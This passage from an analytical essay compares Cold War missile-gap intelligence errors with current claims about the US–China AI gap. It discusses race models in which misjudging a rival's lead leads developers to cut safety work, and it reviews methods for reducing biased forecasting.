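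Satellite photographs largely settled the matter in 1961. In September the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The Air Force dissented again and put the figure at about 50, a quarter of its earlier forecast but still well above everyone else's estimate. This is roughly what Kunda's theory would predict, since the photographs limited what the Air Force could plausibly argue but did not change its incentives.

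The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also wanted Americans to believe in a large missile force. He boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. Both opponents therefore had an interest in the mistaken belief, and nobody with first-hand knowledge had a reason to correct it. An AI developer that exaggerates its progress can similarly find willing believers among rivals who want more government support.

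Politicians made the problem worse. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign, relying on the Air Force's numbers over those he heard from Eisenhower's officials. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the popular story that Kennedy was kept in the dark until he took office. The public was confused partly because, until January 1960, the Pentagon gave Congress figures for how many missiles the Soviets could build, and people compared them with how many America planned to build. A 1968 CIA paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, concluded that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it.

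### Estimates that were too low

American analysts made the opposite mistake soon afterwards. In 1964 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* acknowledges that the agencies underestimated the number of Soviet launchers in the 1960s by about as much as they had previously overestimated it.

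The underestimate seems to have come mainly from analysts' assumption that the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, even though the United States had the same aim and was building more than 1,000. Budget interests can't explain the underestimate, because even the Air Force forecast only 600 to 900. Analysts may also have overcorrected after the embarrassment of the missile gap. A reader who ignored the Air Force because it had been wrong in 1961 would have been further from the truth in 1970.

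### Team B

The low forecasts helped discredit the CIA's estimates among people who already thought the agency too relaxed about the Soviet Union. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, agreed to let a group of outside critics examine the same secret data and write a competing report. The group, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

Some of Team B's criticisms of method were reasonable. In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), it accused the official analysts of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, a mistake that had contributed to the low forecasts. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that other faults Team B identified, such as rivalry between agencies and looking at each weapons programme in isolation, still weaken American assessments.

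Team B corrected the official estimates only upwards, and Garthoff found that virtually all its criticisms of them proved wrong. It expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It described an accelerating military build-up at a time when Soviet leaders had cut the growth of military spending. It even treated the lack of intelligence on a new Soviet method of detecting submarines as ominous, though the Army had argued in 1960 that missing evidence should lower an estimate. An analyst who reasons this way takes both evidence of a weapon and a lack of evidence as signs of danger, so neither can lower the estimate.

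Garthoff had worked on such estimates at the CIA and wrote his review for a CIA publication, so he is not a neutral judge, but the bomber count doesn't depend on his opinion. He also notes that the official estimates of the time generally exaggerated the threat already, so Team B was pushing them further in the wrong direction.

The missile estimates had another flaw that applies to AI. Garthoff points out that American analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed, when the Soviets were partly responding to what America built. A government that expands its arsenal because it believes its rival is ahead may give that rival a reason to build more weapons and actually pull ahead.

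### One Chinese model, three policies

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, people with different policies in mind each found support for them in the same model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued within days of R1's release that it made export controls more important. He wrote that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with the industry's steady efficiency gains. His strongest argument was that a company can smuggle or stockpile thousands of chips, but the much more powerful systems he expected would need millions, which would be far harder to hide. In January 2026 he added that denying chips to authoritarian governments would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. Anthropic would benefit if the controls held back its Chinese competitors.

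Jensen Huang of Nvidia drew the opposite conclusion. In Taipei in May 2025 he called the export controls "a failure" and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. His best argument was that China has a large share of the world's AI researchers, and that cutting them off from American chips pushes them to build on Huawei's. Nvidia had just warned investors that a new restriction could cost it $5.5 billion. That November Huang told the *Financial Times* that China would win the AI race, then said in a statement within hours that China was "nanoseconds behind America".

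American officials disagreed too. On 10 June 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind, and warned that regulating American AI too tightly could let China take the market. Two days later Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department gave Congress his low figure for Huawei's chip production, which suggested that export controls were working, but he warned against complacency because China was catching up quickly. Sacks had a strong point that third countries may buy from Huawei if Washington won't let American companies sell to them. Kessler's best argument was that China would have many more advanced chips without the controls.

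Others used R1 to argue that safety rules should wait. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek's progress showed America's lead was narrow, and asked for relief from state AI laws. Vice-President JD Vance made the best case for this position in an interview that May. He said that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up depending on Chinese AI. A pause by one country also does little for safety if a less careful rival carries on. But the argument depends on what the rival would do, and a benchmark score isn't evidence of that.

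R1 was weak evidence for all these policies. Its chips predated the controls that later covered them, so its success does little to show whether those rules work. To judge the controls, an analyst would have to estimate how good Chinese models would have been without them. Suppose a strong Chinese model had an 80% chance of appearing by January 2025 if the controls were useless and a 65% chance if they were effective. A reader who thought it 50% likely that the controls had failed should then raise that estimate to only about 55% after seeing R1.

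### Doubts about the race, and the stakes of safety advocates

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, questions whether the United States and China are in the race these arguments assume. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese government drive to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and warned that American talk of such a race could help to start one. His argument resembles Garthoff's criticism of the missile estimates. The strongest objection is that DeepSeek openly aims to build AI with general human abilities, and a government can adopt a company's goal quickly or in secret. Chinese policy may also have changed since 2025.

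People who campaign for AI safety have stakes as well. Those who want to slow development have a motive to believe that China would readily cooperate, or that America's lead is so large that a pause would do it little harm. Those who support chip controls as a way to gain time have a motive to believe that the controls work. Organisations that warn about dangerous AI can raise money more easily when AI seems to be advancing fast. Few of these people stand to gain as much money as Nvidia or Anthropic, but attachment to a cause, a reputation or a prediction can also bias their judgment.

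It helps to look for cases where advocates published evidence against their own side. METR did so when it agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk, even though a high risk would make METR's work seem more urgent.

### Why mistakes about rivals are dangerous

A developer that thinks a rival is about to overtake it may skip safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins.

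The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by an amount d. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its caution to just below s − d. It would then expect a payoff of about s − d, compared with (1 − e) × s if it let the leader win. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when:

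s ≤ d ÷ e

The leader therefore sets its caution at d ÷ e or 1, whichever is lower. With e = 1 and a lead (d) of 0.2, its caution is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.6, the chance is 40%. A close race is more dangerous because the leader has to take more risks to stay in front.

Armstrong and colleagues found the overall risk by averaging over all the abilities the teams might have. The table shows their formulas applied to two teams.

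| Range of abilities and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities from 0 to 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Abilities from 0 to 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, the race is safest when the teams know nothing. The first row also shows the surprising result the model became known for, that learning a rival's ability can increase the danger. This result doesn't hold in the second row, where enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more than ability. There, the teams are safer knowing both abilities than knowing only their own.

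The result depends on strong assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Each team chooses its level of caution once, and more caution always slows it down.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the first assumption by adding luck. If one country's score is ahead by k, its chance of winning is:

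σ(m × k)

Here σ is the logistic function that CAISI uses in its scoring, and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the leader has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 98% chance if m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race is safer when both countries know each other's abilities than when each knows only its own, except when small leads are very decisive. Countries compete less when they discover that their abilities are far apart, and this usually outweighs the extra danger when they discover that their abilities are close.

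Whether published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI are dangerous depends partly on how much a small lead is worth. Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American models within months, which suggests that a short lead hasn't been decisive so far. But people who expect AI to start improving itself rapidly think a lead of a few months could soon be decisive.

Both models assume that any information the teams have is accurate, but the leader's rule also shows what a mistake could do. If a leader with e = 1 has a true lead of 0.6 but believes it is 0.2, it will cut its caution from 0.6 to 0.2, doubling the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%. It will do this to hold off a rival that could not have caught it. If its true lead is 0.2 but it believes the lead is 0.6, it will be more careful but may lose the race. A government that fears losing will probably worry more about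 the second mistake, even though the first is worse for safety.

The atomic bomb is a historical example. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to take the possibility of a German bomb seriously, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. By late 1944, an American mission had found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The American project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave it because Germany was not close to building one.

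Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and they were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. This conflicts somewhat with the idea that a country far behind will compete less. Volunteers playing a game aren't governments, but exaggerating a rival's lead could also lead an AI developer to take more risks.

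Racing can also damage safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development leaves researchers less time to study systems at each level of ability, and moves people and computing power from safety work to improving capabilities. It adds that knowing a system is unsafe achieves little if its developer feels unable to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for America and China to cooperate on safety. More secrecy would also leave each side with worse evidence about the other, making it easier for each to believe what it fears.

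### Which remedies work

Telling people to be fair doesn't help much. In a 1984 experiment, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked some students to be as unbiased as possible while reading the death-penalty studies, but this didn't reduce their bias. When the researchers asked other students whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite, the bias disappeared. An official reading CAISI's report on V4 could ask whether its nine benchmarks would have seemed fair if they had shown a two-month gap.

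Having to justify a judgement to others can also make people more careful, but Kunda reports that this worked only if they knew about it before they saw the evidence. A government should therefore tell its analysts before they start that outsiders will review their estimate of the gap. This can also backfire, because people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details.

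Some impressive evidence supports fixing the criteria in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit from the treatment. After that, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Fixing the criteria also can't correct a bias in how they were chosen, which was the remaining worry about CAISI's list of benchmarks.

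Scoring forecasts gives people a reason to care about accuracy. The usual measure is the Brier score:

(forecast probability − outcome)²

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that CAISI's next estimate of the gap will be under six months scores 0.09 if that happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. In a four-year forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, less than an hour of training improved people's scores by 6% to 11%. Barbara Mellers and colleagues later found that participants in a forecasting tournament held more moderate political views than non-participants, which suggests that scoring can also weaken partisan reasoning.

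However, most questions in these tournaments had answers within about a year, and a few results can mislead. The Army and Navy came closest on Soviet missiles in 1961, but the Air Force came closest in its forecast for 1970. An analyst's scores don't mean much without a long record of forecasts on well-defined questions.

The findings of an outside review depend on who chooses the reviewers. The people who proposed Team B already thought the official estimates were too mild. The Rumsfeld Commission of 1998, a later outside panel, also emphasised the worst case. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission concluded that several countries could deploy intercontinental missiles within five years. None of the countries it was worried about did so in that time. The Gujarat pollution auditors, by contrast, became much more accurate under a system that included assigning them at random.

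In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on a test before they know the result. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. They discussed their reasons at length and identified events that would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other, but the exercise did clarify what they disagreed about. The method might work better for disputes about the gap between American and Chinese models, where a test could settle part of the argument within months.

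The CIA analyst Richards Heuer designed another method, analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This draws attention to evidence that fits every explanation and so can't help the analyst choose between them. K3's weakness at hacking, for example, fits both the theory that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 and the theory that it didn't.

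The method has done poorly in tests. In a small 2008 experiment led by Paul Lehner, it reduced bias only among people with no experience of intelligence work. David Mandel and colleagues tested it on 50 intelligence analysts in 2018, and those who used it were no more accurate than those who did not. Averaging several analysts' judgements improved accuracy more. But averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions, and in late 1957 nearly all the American agencies were wrong in the same direction.
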